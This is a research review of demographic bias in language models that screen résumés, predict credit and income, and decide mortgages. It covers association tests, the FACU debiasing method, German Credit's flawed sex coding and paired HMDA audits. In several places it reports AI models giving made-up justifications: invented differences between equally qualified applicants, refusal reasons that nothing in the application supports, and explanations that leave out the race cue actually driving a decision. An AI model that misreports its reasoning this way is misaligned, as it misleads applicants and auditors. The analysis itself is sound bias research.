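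Qwen also gave profiles lower scores when they included a name. Compared with the anonymous version, scores were 2.7 points lower for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. The larger penalty for rare surnames comes from fewer profiles, and its confidence interval overlaps the others.

### How much the missing correlation shows

Across the eight models, the association score and the decision effect correlated at 0.20 (*p* = 0.63). With so few models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.71 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.59 to 0.79, so the result is compatible with a strong positive relationship, none, or a negative one.

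The 0.20 correlation also mixes incompatible units, because a point from Llama means much more than a point from Claude. The correlation changes to -0.19 when calculated from the standardised effects in the table, and this change of sign shows that it contains little information.

The researcher also paired each elite surname with a common one and compared the ten pairs within each model. Across these 80 combinations, the correlation was 0.07 (*p* = 0.57). If the combinations were independent, the upper limit of the confidence interval would be about 0.28. But the combinations share models and surnames, so the true interval is probably wider. Each pair's decision effect is also based on only about 19 profiles, assuming the profiles are divided equally among the pairs, and noise in those effects pulls the correlation towards zero.

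Gemini and Claude had the two strongest associations, above 50 points, but their decisions hardly changed with the surname. These results are better evidence than either correlation, and they show that a strong association was not enough to produce unequal decisions in these two models under these conditions. *Can AI Judge You?* also found no overall difference in résumé scores between names, although there may have been one for some combinations of model and job.

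Under these conditions, a surname could have little effect on the scores. The main prompts specified the weight of each kind of evidence, so a capable model could calculate the score. Gemini's scores were on average within 1.4 points of the formula's, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In a variation without the weights, the models received the same evidence but had to form their own judgement. No difference between elite and common surnames remained significant in that variation after correction for multiple tests. The largest effect the paper lists was for Mistral, which gave elite surnames 0.98 points more.

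### A prompted association test that did predict decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to models whose vectors researchers can't inspect. They gave a model two names or group labels and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two after each word. With the names Julia (*a*) and Ben (*b*), and words about home (*A*) and work (*B*), the score is

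$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)} + \frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)} - 1$$

*N*(*a*, *A*) is the number of home words the model gave to Julia, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If Julia gets six home words and two work words, while Ben gets one home word and five work words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 - 1, or about 0.58. The score ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

The second test measured decisions. In the hiring version, the model wrote short profiles of two applicants (for example, Lakisha Jones and Kristen Baker) and advertisements for two jobs, such as secretary and executive. It then recommended one applicant for each job. Bai and colleagues counted how often the choice followed the stereotype, with 50% as the unbiased baseline.

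One study tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models from 2023 and 2024: two GPT models, two Claude 3 models and four smaller open models. Most of the associations and decisions followed the stereotypes, including about 65% of the decisions in the main run, averaged over all the models.

To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the association and decision tests in a single prompt and analysed 617 responses. The correlation between association scores and stereotyped decisions was 0.35 for individual responses and 0.65 when they averaged the responses for each stereotype. The odds of a stereotyped decision rose by a factor of 2.68 for each one-unit increase in the association score. In their regression, the chance of a stereotyped decision was 61% at a score of 0 and 81% at a score of 1.

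They also computed WEAT scores from an OpenAI embedding model, because they had no access to GPT-4's own vectors. These scores correlated with the decisions at only 0.19 for individual responses and 0.47 for stereotypes. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites the study as evidence that prompted association tests predict real-world bias better than tests of a model's vectors.

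Using a single prompt for both the word associations and the decision is a serious weakness. When GPT-4 recommended who should lead a workshop on careers, its answer already contained a list that paired Ben with "office" and "salary". Language models tend to stay consistent with earlier text, so the list may have influenced the decision. The correlation therefore shows that two parts of one answer agree, but not that a separate association test could predict a later decision.

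Bai and colleagues also ran the two tests separately and published the results in supplementary tables. For GPT-4, the correlation between the separate tests across the 21 stereotypes in the main run is about -0.10, or about zero without one extreme association score. This comparison is rough because the decisions differ from one stereotype to the next, but it does not reproduce the 0.65 correlation from the combined prompt.

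GPT-4's association score for Black names was -0.003, yet it recommended the Black applicant for the lower-status job in 84% of cases. An auditor who relied on the association test would have missed one of the model's strongest hiring biases. The test paired names with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the hiring decision was about job status. Katô and Miyao criticised the standard WEAT lists for the same kind of mismatch.

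The two studies also conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the tables by Bai and colleagues, average association and average decision bias have a correlation of 0.32 across eight models. The equivalent correlation in the Chilean study was 0.20. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero or from the other.

Neither study measured representations directly, since both association tests record a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which used a similar test on 24 models, describes its scores as explicit associations between words, not unconscious attitudes. The Chilean results therefore don't show whether Gemini's vectors for an application lacked information about the surname's status, or whether the information was there but didn't affect Gemini's decisions.

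### Whether stereotypes fill gaps in the evidence

In the 2024 preprint of their study, Bai and colleagues endorse a suggestion from research on people that researchers ask under what conditions associations and behaviour go together, rather than whether they do. One possible condition is that the model has little other information about the applicant. Its associations with a surname may affect its decision if it is given only the surname, but not if it is also given the applicant's grades and experience.

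The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021), makes this distinction. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with a phone, and the model must answer who was uncomfortable using it. The short version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A longer version adds which of them was struggling. Each question also has a reversed form (who was comfortable?), so that a model that names the same group in both forms is not counted as stereotyping.

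Across 58,492 questions, the models of the time relied heavily on stereotypes when the text was ambiguous. They did much better when the text contained the answer, but were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when that answer fitted a stereotype. Researchers still build on the format, as in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a version for the Philippines.

The Chilean study and the study by Bai and colleagues lie near opposite ends of this scale. The models in the Chilean study received four kinds of evidence and usually a formula for combining them, while GPT-4, in the other study, received two names and had to invent the evidence. In one response, it gave Barnes leadership skills and Chang administrative expertise, then recommended Barnes for the executive post and Chang for the secretarial one. The recommendation follows from the profiles, so the stereotype may have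 entered when GPT-4 wrote them. Real applicants supply their own histories, but a model that summarises résumés before scoring them still has some choice in how it describes each applicant.

This contrast is consistent with the idea that stereotypes fill gaps in information, but it doesn't establish it, because the studies also used different models, groups and decisions. Bai and colleagues asked for a choice between two people, while the Chilean study asked for a score for one profile at a time. That difference could matter, because GPT-4o-mini had shown much larger differences between groups in Wen and colleagues' rankings than in their individual scores.

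Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that comparing people itself contributes to the bias. They had GPT-4 write a profile of only one person and answer yes or no to a single suggestion, such as whether a woman should take a science class. GPT-4 had as little evidence as before but showed less bias, recommending science to women 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Part of the reduction may come from the yes-or-no format. In the hiring tests of *Can AI Judge You?*, yes-or-no answers were too coarse to reflect relevant changes in an applicant's qualifications.

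The option to decline also matters, because GPT-4, Qwen and GPT-5.4 Mini gave stereotyped answers on thin evidence mainly when they had to choose. GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked information on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, but it followed stereotypes when it had to assign two people to two jobs. Qwen and GPT-5.4 Mini gave elite Chilean surnames far more high-status points in the forced test, but declined to infer anything from the surnames when they had that option.

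Detailed evidence does not guarantee equal treatment either. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, names affected decisions even though the models had real résumés. But the effects favoured Black applicants and women, so they don't look like the result of stereotypes used in place of missing evidence.

A researcher could test the idea properly by removing the four kinds of evidence from the Chilean profiles one at a time, keeping the models, surnames and scoring instructions the same. If models rely more on stereotypes when they have less evidence, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames should grow with each removal, and grow most in models such as Gemini that have the strongest associations. Neither study varied the amount of evidence in this way.

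Applicants near a cut-off are often equally good, so even detailed résumés can leave a model with little basis for choosing between them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of equally qualified applicants and allowed them to abstain. When the résumés revealed race or gender, most models still chose one applicant in more than 10% of cases. Some described the two as equally qualified, then justified the choice with an invented difference, such as better formatting. When the résumés stated group membership explicitly, for example through extracurricular activities, models overrated white men in 14% of cases and members of the other groups in 24% on average, so the preferences did not simply follow the usual stereotypes. Allowing models to abstain also changed the groups' relative selection rates, so an audit that forces a choice can give a different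 result from one that allows abstention.

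## Credit and income predictions after gender stereotypes are reduced

The Chilean surname study compared stereotypes with decisions without altering the stereotypes. In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to stop associating women with poverty and men with wealth, then used the models to predict who repays a loan, who earns a high income and who has a job. Most of the gender gaps in the predictions shrank, but by much less than the stereotypes did. The researchers extended this result in a 2026 revision. Steed and colleagues, by contrast, reduced bias in RoBERTa's word vectors before fine-tuning and saw almost no change in its errors.

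### From a table row to a sentence

The three models were Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion). Each made predictions on three public datasets. German Credit describes 1,000 bank loans and whether the borrowers kept to the terms. Adult contains 1994 US census data on 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. ACS Employment comes from a Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict which of 22,835 people in Utah had a job in 2018. Only German Credit involves a lender, and the other two datasets contain no applications for jobs or credit.

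A language model needs text, so the researchers turned each column of a table into a short statement. One person in Adult becomes "workclass is Private. hours-per-week is 46. sex is male. age is 27", followed by the remaining columns. The most informative columns come first, in case the text exceeds the model's length limit. The choice of format can affect the results, since *Accept or Deny?* (2025) finds that gender gaps in loan predictions change with it.

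Arzaghi and colleagues used each model in two ways. In the first, they kept the model's weights fixed and used it only to convert the text into an embedding. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, on the labelled rows to predict the outcome from the numbers in the embedding.

In the other arrangement, the researchers used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the language model to answer yes or no. This method keeps the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, their settings train 131,072 new numbers, compared with 16.8 million original weights. Neither arrangement overwrites the original weights, so a repair made beforehand is more likely to survive than under ordinary fine-tuning.

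### Balancing two answers

The stereotype reduction happens before the model processes any of the three datasets. It trains the model on questions about money, each with a stereotyped answer and the opposite answer. When the question is who struggles to repay loans, the stereotyped answer is "women" and the opposite is "men". For questions about wealth, the two answers are switched. Before this training, Llama gave "women" 78% of the probability it assigned to the two answers on the poverty questions and "men" 22%, a gap of 0.560.

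The researchers call their method fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU). Training adjusts all the model's weights to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \log P(s) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log P(a) \;+\; \lambda_3 \bigl(P(s) - P(a)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_4\, \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P)$$

*P*(*s*) is the probability of the stereotyped answer, *P*(*a*) is the probability of the opposite answer, and the λs set the weight of each term. The λ₁ term shrinks as the stereotyped answer becomes less likely, and the λ₂ term shrinks as the opposite answer becomes more likely. Both terms can keep shrinking after the two answers become equally likely. Lowering *P*(*s*) from 1% to 0.1% reduces the λ₁ term as much as lowering it from 50% to 5%, so training could continue until the model had learned the reverse stereotype.

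The squared difference prevents this because it is smallest when the two answers are equally likely. With shares of 78% and 22%, it is 0.31, and with 53% and 47%, it is below 0.004. The last term keeps the model close to its original state. It measures how far the new model's probabilities *P* differ from the original model's *P*₀ on a separate set of general questions.

When Arzaghi and colleagues left out the squared difference, Gemma and Phi gave "men" 100% and 99% of the probability on poverty questions, replacing one stereotype with a stronger one. Llama still favoured "women", with a gap of 0.390. With all four terms, the gap fell to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi. (The 2025 version lists Phi's original gap as 0.565, which does not match the probabilities beside it.) Using all four terms was not always necessary, since Gemma's gap fell to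 0.074 when the researchers trained it only to prefer the opposite answer. The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

The method worked less well on questions about wealth, and two of the three models ended up associating wealth with men more strongly than before. According to the 2025 version, Llama's gap fell from 0.132 to 0.025. The share of the probability given to "men" rose from 38% to 57.5% in Gemma, which had originally associated wealth with women, and from 50.6% to 57.2% in Phi.

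The researchers also tested the repaired models on two broader collections of stereotypes. On CrowS-Pairs, which contrasts stereotyped sentences with altered versions, the gap fell by 31% in Llama, 25% in Gemma and 5% in Phi. On the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, the reductions were 38%, 47% and 10%. FACU therefore affects more than the questions used in training, but a 90% reduction on those questions does not mean that a model has lost 90% of its gender stereotypes.

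### Small improvements in most predictions

Arzaghi and colleagues measured three gender gaps in the predictions: the demographic parity gap, the difference in accuracy between men and women, and the equalized odds gap. They calculated the equalized odds gap by adding the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates, so it can reach 2. The hypothetical hiring program with gaps of 20 and 10 points would score 0.30 on this last measure.

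The table shows averages over the three models and the two ways of using them, calculated from the published results. The logistic regression in the third column uses the tabular data directly, without a language model.

| Dataset | Gap | Logistic regression only | Language models before FACU | Language models after FACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment | Demographic parity | 0.215 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
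| ACS Employment | Equalized odds | 0.612 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Adult | Demographic parity | 0.326 | 0.312 | 0.307 |
| Adult | Equalized odds | 0.365 | 0.318 | 0.298 |
| German Credit | Demographic parity | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| German Credit | Equalized odds | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.149 |

FACU narrowed the gap in 47 of 54 comparisons, which covered every combination of three models, two uses, three datasets and three measures. The gap narrowed in all 18 comparisons on ACS Employment, 17 of 18 on Adult and 12 of 18 on German Credit.

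The average gaps in the table all fell, but only by 2% to 14%, while the stereotype gap on poverty questions fell by 85% to 93%. The 2025 version highlights an 82% fall in the demographic parity gap, from 0.080 to 0.014, for Llama's embeddings on ACS Employment. But both gaps were measured with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds a copy of every training row with the sex changed. FACU alone reduced the gap from 0.084 to 0.071.

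The revised paper tests the direction of the changes in the fine-tuned classifiers. FACU narrowed the demographic parity gap in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and narrowed the equalized odds gap in eight as well. If each result were equally likely to go either way, at least eight of nine would favour FACU about 2% of the time. This test gives a change of 0.002 as much weight as a change of 0.1, and it treats the nine results as independent although they come from only three datasets. Adding the rows with the sex changed made the improvements more consistent, and all three measures were then statistically significant.

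### Whether the stereotype was responsible

FACU adjusts billions of weights, which changes more than the stereotype, so the improvements may have another cause. The researchers compared the repaired models with untouched ones, but not with a model trained for equally long on questions unrelated to gender. That comparison would have shown how much of the improvement came from the additional training.

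Some results also fit poorly with the idea that weaker stereotypes caused the improvement. The association between gender and wealth seems the most relevant to predicting high incomes. In Gemma, this association shifted towards men, yet the equalized odds gap of the Gemma classifier on Adult fell from 0.315 to 0.280. Phi's stereotypes changed the least on the two broader collections, but its equalized odds gaps on ACS Employment and Adult narrowed more on average than those of the other two models. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no direct relationship between the size of the stereotype and the size of the outcome gap.

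A clearer test would use the models that FACU's squared term was designed to prevent. Without that term, Gemma associated poverty almost entirely with men. If this association influences predictions about money, a classifier built on that model should favour women, or at least favour men much less. The published tests of outcomes cover the balanced models but not those with the reversed stereotype.

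In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found that the names changed the models' internal states but produced no gap in approvals.

### Gaps that remain without a language model

The logistic regression on the original columns was not trained on text, but it had wider gaps than the average language model on all three datasets, so part of the disparity must come from the data. On Adult, the language models' average demographic parity gap was 0.312 before the repair, close to the logistic regression's 0.326. A repair that affects only what a model learned from text does not change the differences between men and women in the data.

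Adding copies of the rows with the sex changed helps show where those differences lie. In the enlarged training data, men and women have identical records and outcomes, so sex alone no longer helps predict the outcome. For logistic regression, this reduced the demographic parity gap on ACS Employment from 0.215 to 0.142, but the gap on Adult rose from 0.326 to 0.333. The classifier must have been using other columns that differ between men and women, such as occupation, working hours and marital status.

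As with the biographies, even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap. In the Utah data, that gap would be 0.10, because 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs. The language models' average gap was already smaller than this before the repair, so narrowing it moved it further from the real difference in employment. The equalized odds gap, which would be zero for a perfect classifier, also fell in all six tests on this dataset.

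In other experiments, a language model's earlier training had more influence when the model had no labelled rows to learn from. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, asked GPT-3.5 to predict incomes in the Adult dataset from a description of the task and a person's details. Its true positive rate was 48.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. Random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks trained on the data had much smaller gaps.

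GPT-3.5 received none of the labels in Adult, so they can't have caused its gap. The gap could have come from a stereotype or from accurate knowledge that men more often had high incomes in the 1990s. When Liu and colleagues deleted the person's sex from the text, the gap narrowed to 27.3 points. The remaining text contained proxies for sex, including a "relationship" column in which some people appear as husbands or wives. Providing labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tuning the model reduced the gaps moderately, but they remained larger than those of the simpler methods.

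Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the labels, which may partly explain why the repair had so little left to change. However, the sentence format gives FACU an advantage it would rarely have in practice, because every row states the person's sex in words and FACU trains the model to treat "men" and "women" alike. US lenders cannot legally use an applicant's sex to decide on credit, so a real application would reveal it mainly through proxies, such as the word "husband" or an occupation that few women hold. The experiments do not measure whether FACU weakens the effect of these proxies.

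### What German Credit can measure

Six of the seven comparisons in which FACU widened a gap come from German Credit, though results on that dataset were mixed. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.097 to 0.082 for Phi's embeddings but rose from 0.130 to 0.240 for the fine-tuned Llama classifier.

The dataset is too small to support firm conclusions about either change. By the usual coding, which *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) also uses, it contains 310 women and 690 men, of whom 109 women and 191 men defaulted. If the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing, a test set would include about 22 women who defaulted, and changing the prediction for one of them would alter the women's false positive rate by 4.5 points. The published figures are averages over three such test sets, so that one change would move the average by 1.5 points, as much as Phi's improvement. Seven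 such changes would account for most of Llama's deterioration.

The fine-tuned classifiers also predicted repayment badly. Because 700 of the 1,000 loans were good, a program that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. The three classifiers were right 67% to 68% of the time before the repair and 64% to 68% after it. Half of the comparisons on German Credit therefore come from models a lender would have no reason to use.

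As in Nguyen and Tan's hiring tests, some models had misleadingly small gaps because they gave all or nearly all applicants the same decision. Without fine-tuning, Gemma rejected every applicant, which gave it a demographic parity gap of zero and an accuracy of 30%. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had almost no gap because it classified nearly everyone as a good risk.

A more basic problem is that German Credit does not record who is a woman. The original documentation lists one code for marital status and sex as covering only women who were married, separated or divorced. *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected release of the data, explains that the code also covers single men. No one can separate the two groups, so the 310 "women" include an unknown number of men. The gender gaps on this dataset, and the changes in them, therefore have no clear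 meaning. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) advises treating any experiment that extracts a sex variable from German Credit as noisy at best.

Even with the right codes, the data would be a poor guide to lending today. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the bank had approved all of them, so the data contain nothing about the people it turned away. The sample also has a far larger share of bad loans than the bank would normally have had.

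The other two datasets are larger and record sex properly, but results on Adult depend heavily on the income threshold, which was arbitrarily set at $50,000. All three tests also compare only men with women. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review of newer prediction models, lists fairness as a direction for future research and calls for tests that cover several protected characteristics and their combinations.

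### Descriptions written by real borrowers

Lenders have little reason to turn a table of incomes and debts into sentences, so learned representations of text are more useful to them when borrowers write something themselves. In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) studied such text using 119,101 loans from Lending Club, a US platform where individuals lent money to one another. Between 2008 and 2014, borrowers could explain in their own words why they wanted a loan. About 15% of the loans in the study ended in default.

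The researchers fine-tuned BERT to give each loan a risk score by predicting default from the description alone. BERT never scored a description it had been trained on. They then gave a second model, which combines many decision trees, BERT's risk score and the borrower's income, debts, credit score, employment history, home ownership and state, as well as the amount and purpose of the loan.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen loan that defaulted receives a higher risk estimate than one that was repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5. The program reached 0.6575 without the BERT score and 0.6644 with it, a small but statistically significant improvement. The BERT score alone reached 0.5714, slightly better than the four categorical facts about the loan and borrower. A set of simpler measures of the text, such as its length and readability, reached 0.5309.

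The text score was the third most influential input in the combined program, even though it added little accuracy. It correlated only weakly with income and the credit score. Shorter descriptions tended to receive higher risk scores, and several of the descriptions with the highest scores contained spelling or grammar mistakes. The extreme scores were not very reliable, since only one of the five loans with the highest scores defaulted, as did one of the five with the lowest.

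Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo describe two loans for which the text score influenced the prediction more than any other input. One borrower wanted to build a swimming pool to enjoy with his wife and children, and received a low risk score. The other wrote in halting English about missed payments and the cost of taking their mother's body to Nicaragua for burial, and received a high one. Both predictions were correct, and the missed payments alone would justify concern. But the descriptions also suggest the first borrower's sex and, partly through the mistakes in English, the second's national origin. US law prohibits lenders from discriminating on either basis.

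The Lending Club data do not record sex, race or national origin, so the study can't compare approval or error rates between groups. Researchers could still run a paired test by correcting the spelling and grammar in each description, leaving the facts unchanged, and measuring how much the risk score falls. They could also replace "wife" with "husband", or Nicaragua with Nebraska. Repeating the test on a BERT model without pre-training, as Steed and colleagues did with RoBERTa, would help show whether any difference came from pre-training on general text or from training on the record of defaults.

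## Language models deciding mortgage applications

Public records make paired tests easier to run on mortgages than on personal loans. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US lenders report the income, loan amount, location and outcome for each application, and their reasons for any refusal. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues gave four open language models thousands of these applications twice, with the same finances but a different neighbourhood. Three of the models refused applicants more often when the neighbourhood had a large minority population.

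### One application in two neighbourhoods

The applications were for conventional home-purchase loans in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas in 2023, and lenders had refused all of them. Each home was in a census tract where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers tried to match each application with a second tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and less than 20% Hispanic. The second tract's income relative to the area also had to be within 10% of the original tract's. They found a match for 8,373 applications.

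The prompt gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), and the loan's type and purpose. The versions differed only in two further lines, which gave the tract's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. The model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report.

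Llama 3.1 refused the minority version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and minority group. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the White ones, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding. The approval rate for the minority versions was 69% of the rate for the White ones, well below four-fifths. Llama-Open-Finance, a version fine-tuned for finance, had significant gaps in 13 combinations and Qwen2.5 in 11. Mistral had significant gaps in only two, neither above 2.3 points.

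The prompt named no state or city, and it gave the tract's minority share without specifying which minority, so nothing in it identified an application as coming from, say, a Hispanic tract in New York. Agarwal and colleagues report smaller gaps for Asian tracts than for Black and Hispanic ones, but the models can't have applied different stereotypes to the three groups. The difference must come from the applicants' finances or from the two tract figures. For example, Asian tracts may have had lower minority shares because the threshold for them was lower.

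The design also matched tracts only approximately on income. If the nearest White tract tended to be slightly richer, part of the gap could reflect income. Changing only the minority share would have ruled this out.

Lenders had refused all these applicants, so the sample probably contains many borderline or risky cases. The gaps may be smaller among ordinary applicants, because a model would approve most of them in either neighbourhood.

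### Stating the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested how stating an applicant's race in the prompt affects a model's loan decisions. They drew 1,000 applications from the 2022 HMDA records. Because the public files omit credit scores, they presented each application with scores of 640, 715 and 790, and paired each score with both "Black" and "White", for a total of 6,000 prompts. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or reject each loan and choose an interest rate.

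GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and set their interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. It approved 91% of all applications, so the approval rates were about 87% for Black applicants and 95% for white applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.91, would pass the four-fifths rule, yet the model refused Black applicants nearly three times as often. Being listed as Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as having a credit score 120 points lower.

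The gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points for approval and 0.47 percentage points for the interest rate. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All seven assigned higher interest rates to Black applicants, and most also approved them less often. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants but nearly all of those about white applicants. Its approval gap was 9.8 points among the prompts it answered.

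A real lender would be more likely to give a model a name or an address than a statement of race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race line with distinctively Black or white names, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for the interest rate. They also compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state. Interest rates were 0.06 points higher in the cities with the largest shares, and approvals did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues describe a tract's minority share as a proxy, but their prompt stated that share as a percentage, which is a much plainer cue than a city's name.

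For comparison, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that applicants' recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals by real lenders. Risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Instructions to avoid bias

Bowen and colleagues then added a sentence before each question telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias in its decision. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest rate gap by 30%.

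An earlier version of the paper from July 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, reported that the instruction worked. The August 2025 revision keeps this result but cautions that the same instruction may not suit every setting. It also replaces "bias" with "disparities" in the title, as do the slides that Bowen and colleagues prepared for January 2026.

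Agarwal and colleagues gave the model three instructions, with much less success. The first was to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending. The second was to consider only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. The third was to act as a fair lending examiner, with a warning that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

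| Model | No instruction | Obey the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

These averages give 44 applications from Black tracts in California the same weight as 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. If every application counts equally, Llama 3.1's gap without an instruction is 10.4 points instead of 12.0. The audit also doesn't test whether the changes between columns are statistically significant, so a rise from 4.1 to 4.6 may be due to chance.

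Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model, whereas the four open models have only 7 to 8 billion weights and may follow instructions less reliably. Agarwal and colleagues also put their instructions in the system message, the part of the prompt that sets general rules, and used a chat format on which Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had not been trained. They acknowledge that this may have changed how much the instructions influenced the models.

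A model may also find it easier to apply an instruction about bias to a line that states race than to one about a neighbourhood. The results for Llama 3.1 fit this explanation, because the instruction that named the neighbourhood halved its gap, while the general appeal to the law hardly reduced it. But naming the neighbourhood made little difference in Llama-Open-Finance, and the examiner role, which also named the neighbourhood, widened Llama 3.1's gap.

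Another difference is that GPT-4 Turbo received a credit score and the open models did not. Because the open models had less financial information, the neighbourhood may have influenced their decisions more, regardless of the instructions.

Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo and only on applications that stated the applicant's race, so their results don't show whether it would close the smaller gaps that names and cities produced. A direct comparison would give both groups of models the same applications and instructions, once with the applicant's race and once with the neighbourhood's minority share.

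### Reasons for refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give applicants they refuse the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Applicants can use these reasons to prepare a stronger application or dispute a mistake. For example, someone refused because of debt can pay some of it off, but someone whose only stated reason is "other" doesn't know what to change or dispute.

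Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the reasons each model chose when it refused both versions of an application. The minority version usually received more reasons, even from Mistral, which had almost no gap in its decisions. The table shows how often four of the nine reasons, and "other", appeared in some of the combinations with large or notable gaps.

| Model and tracts | Reason | Minority version | White version |
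|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance, Hispanic, New York | Insufficient cash | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance, Black, Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5, Black, Illinois | Incomplete application | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral, Hispanic, New York | Other | 51.3% | 7.7% |

Some of these reasons have no basis in the application. The prompt did not mention credit history or savings, so a lender that copied Llama-Open-Finance's reasons into a letter would be giving applicants from either neighbourhood made-up reasons. The collateral was also the same in both versions, since the loan-to-value ratio did not change.

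The stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a refusal. The models had to write the decision before the reasons, so the written reasons cannot have led to it. Karvonen and Marks also found that Claude's explanations never mentioned race or gender, even when changing a name had changed its decision.

None of the nine standard reasons refers to the neighbourhood. If the minority share contributed to a refusal, the model could not report this accurately, and "collateral" and "other" may have been the closest options. Adding "neighbourhood characteristics" to the list would show whether the models select it.

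Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the real lender had given. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on either list. If a lender cited debt and collateral and a model cited these plus credit history and cash, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. In three models the score was slightly lower for the minority version, which suggests that the lender had not given most of the extra reasons.

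The paper's conclusion that instructions against bias increase the use of "other" for minority neighbourhoods is only partly right. Without an instruction, the models chose "other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number rose to 35 when the models were told to obey the law and to 29 when they were given the examiner role, but fell to 15 when they were told to ignore the neighbourhood.

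The instruction to obey the law also changed the reasons Qwen2.5 gave for refusals. For Black tracts in Illinois, the minority version now received fewer reasons than the White version (4.39 against 5.21), but 68.1% of its refusals cited "other", compared with 41.7% for the White version. An auditor who only counted reasons would have concluded that the instruction helped minority applicants.

### Stereotype, property value or default risk

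A large minority population in the area could affect a model's decision in several ways. The model may stereotype minority borrowers as unreliable. It may have learned that homes in such areas gain less value, which would make the property worse security for the loan. Or it may treat the minority share as a sign of default risk because the two are correlated in its training text. The first and third possibilities overlap, since stereotyping borrowers as unreliable implies that they are more likely to default.

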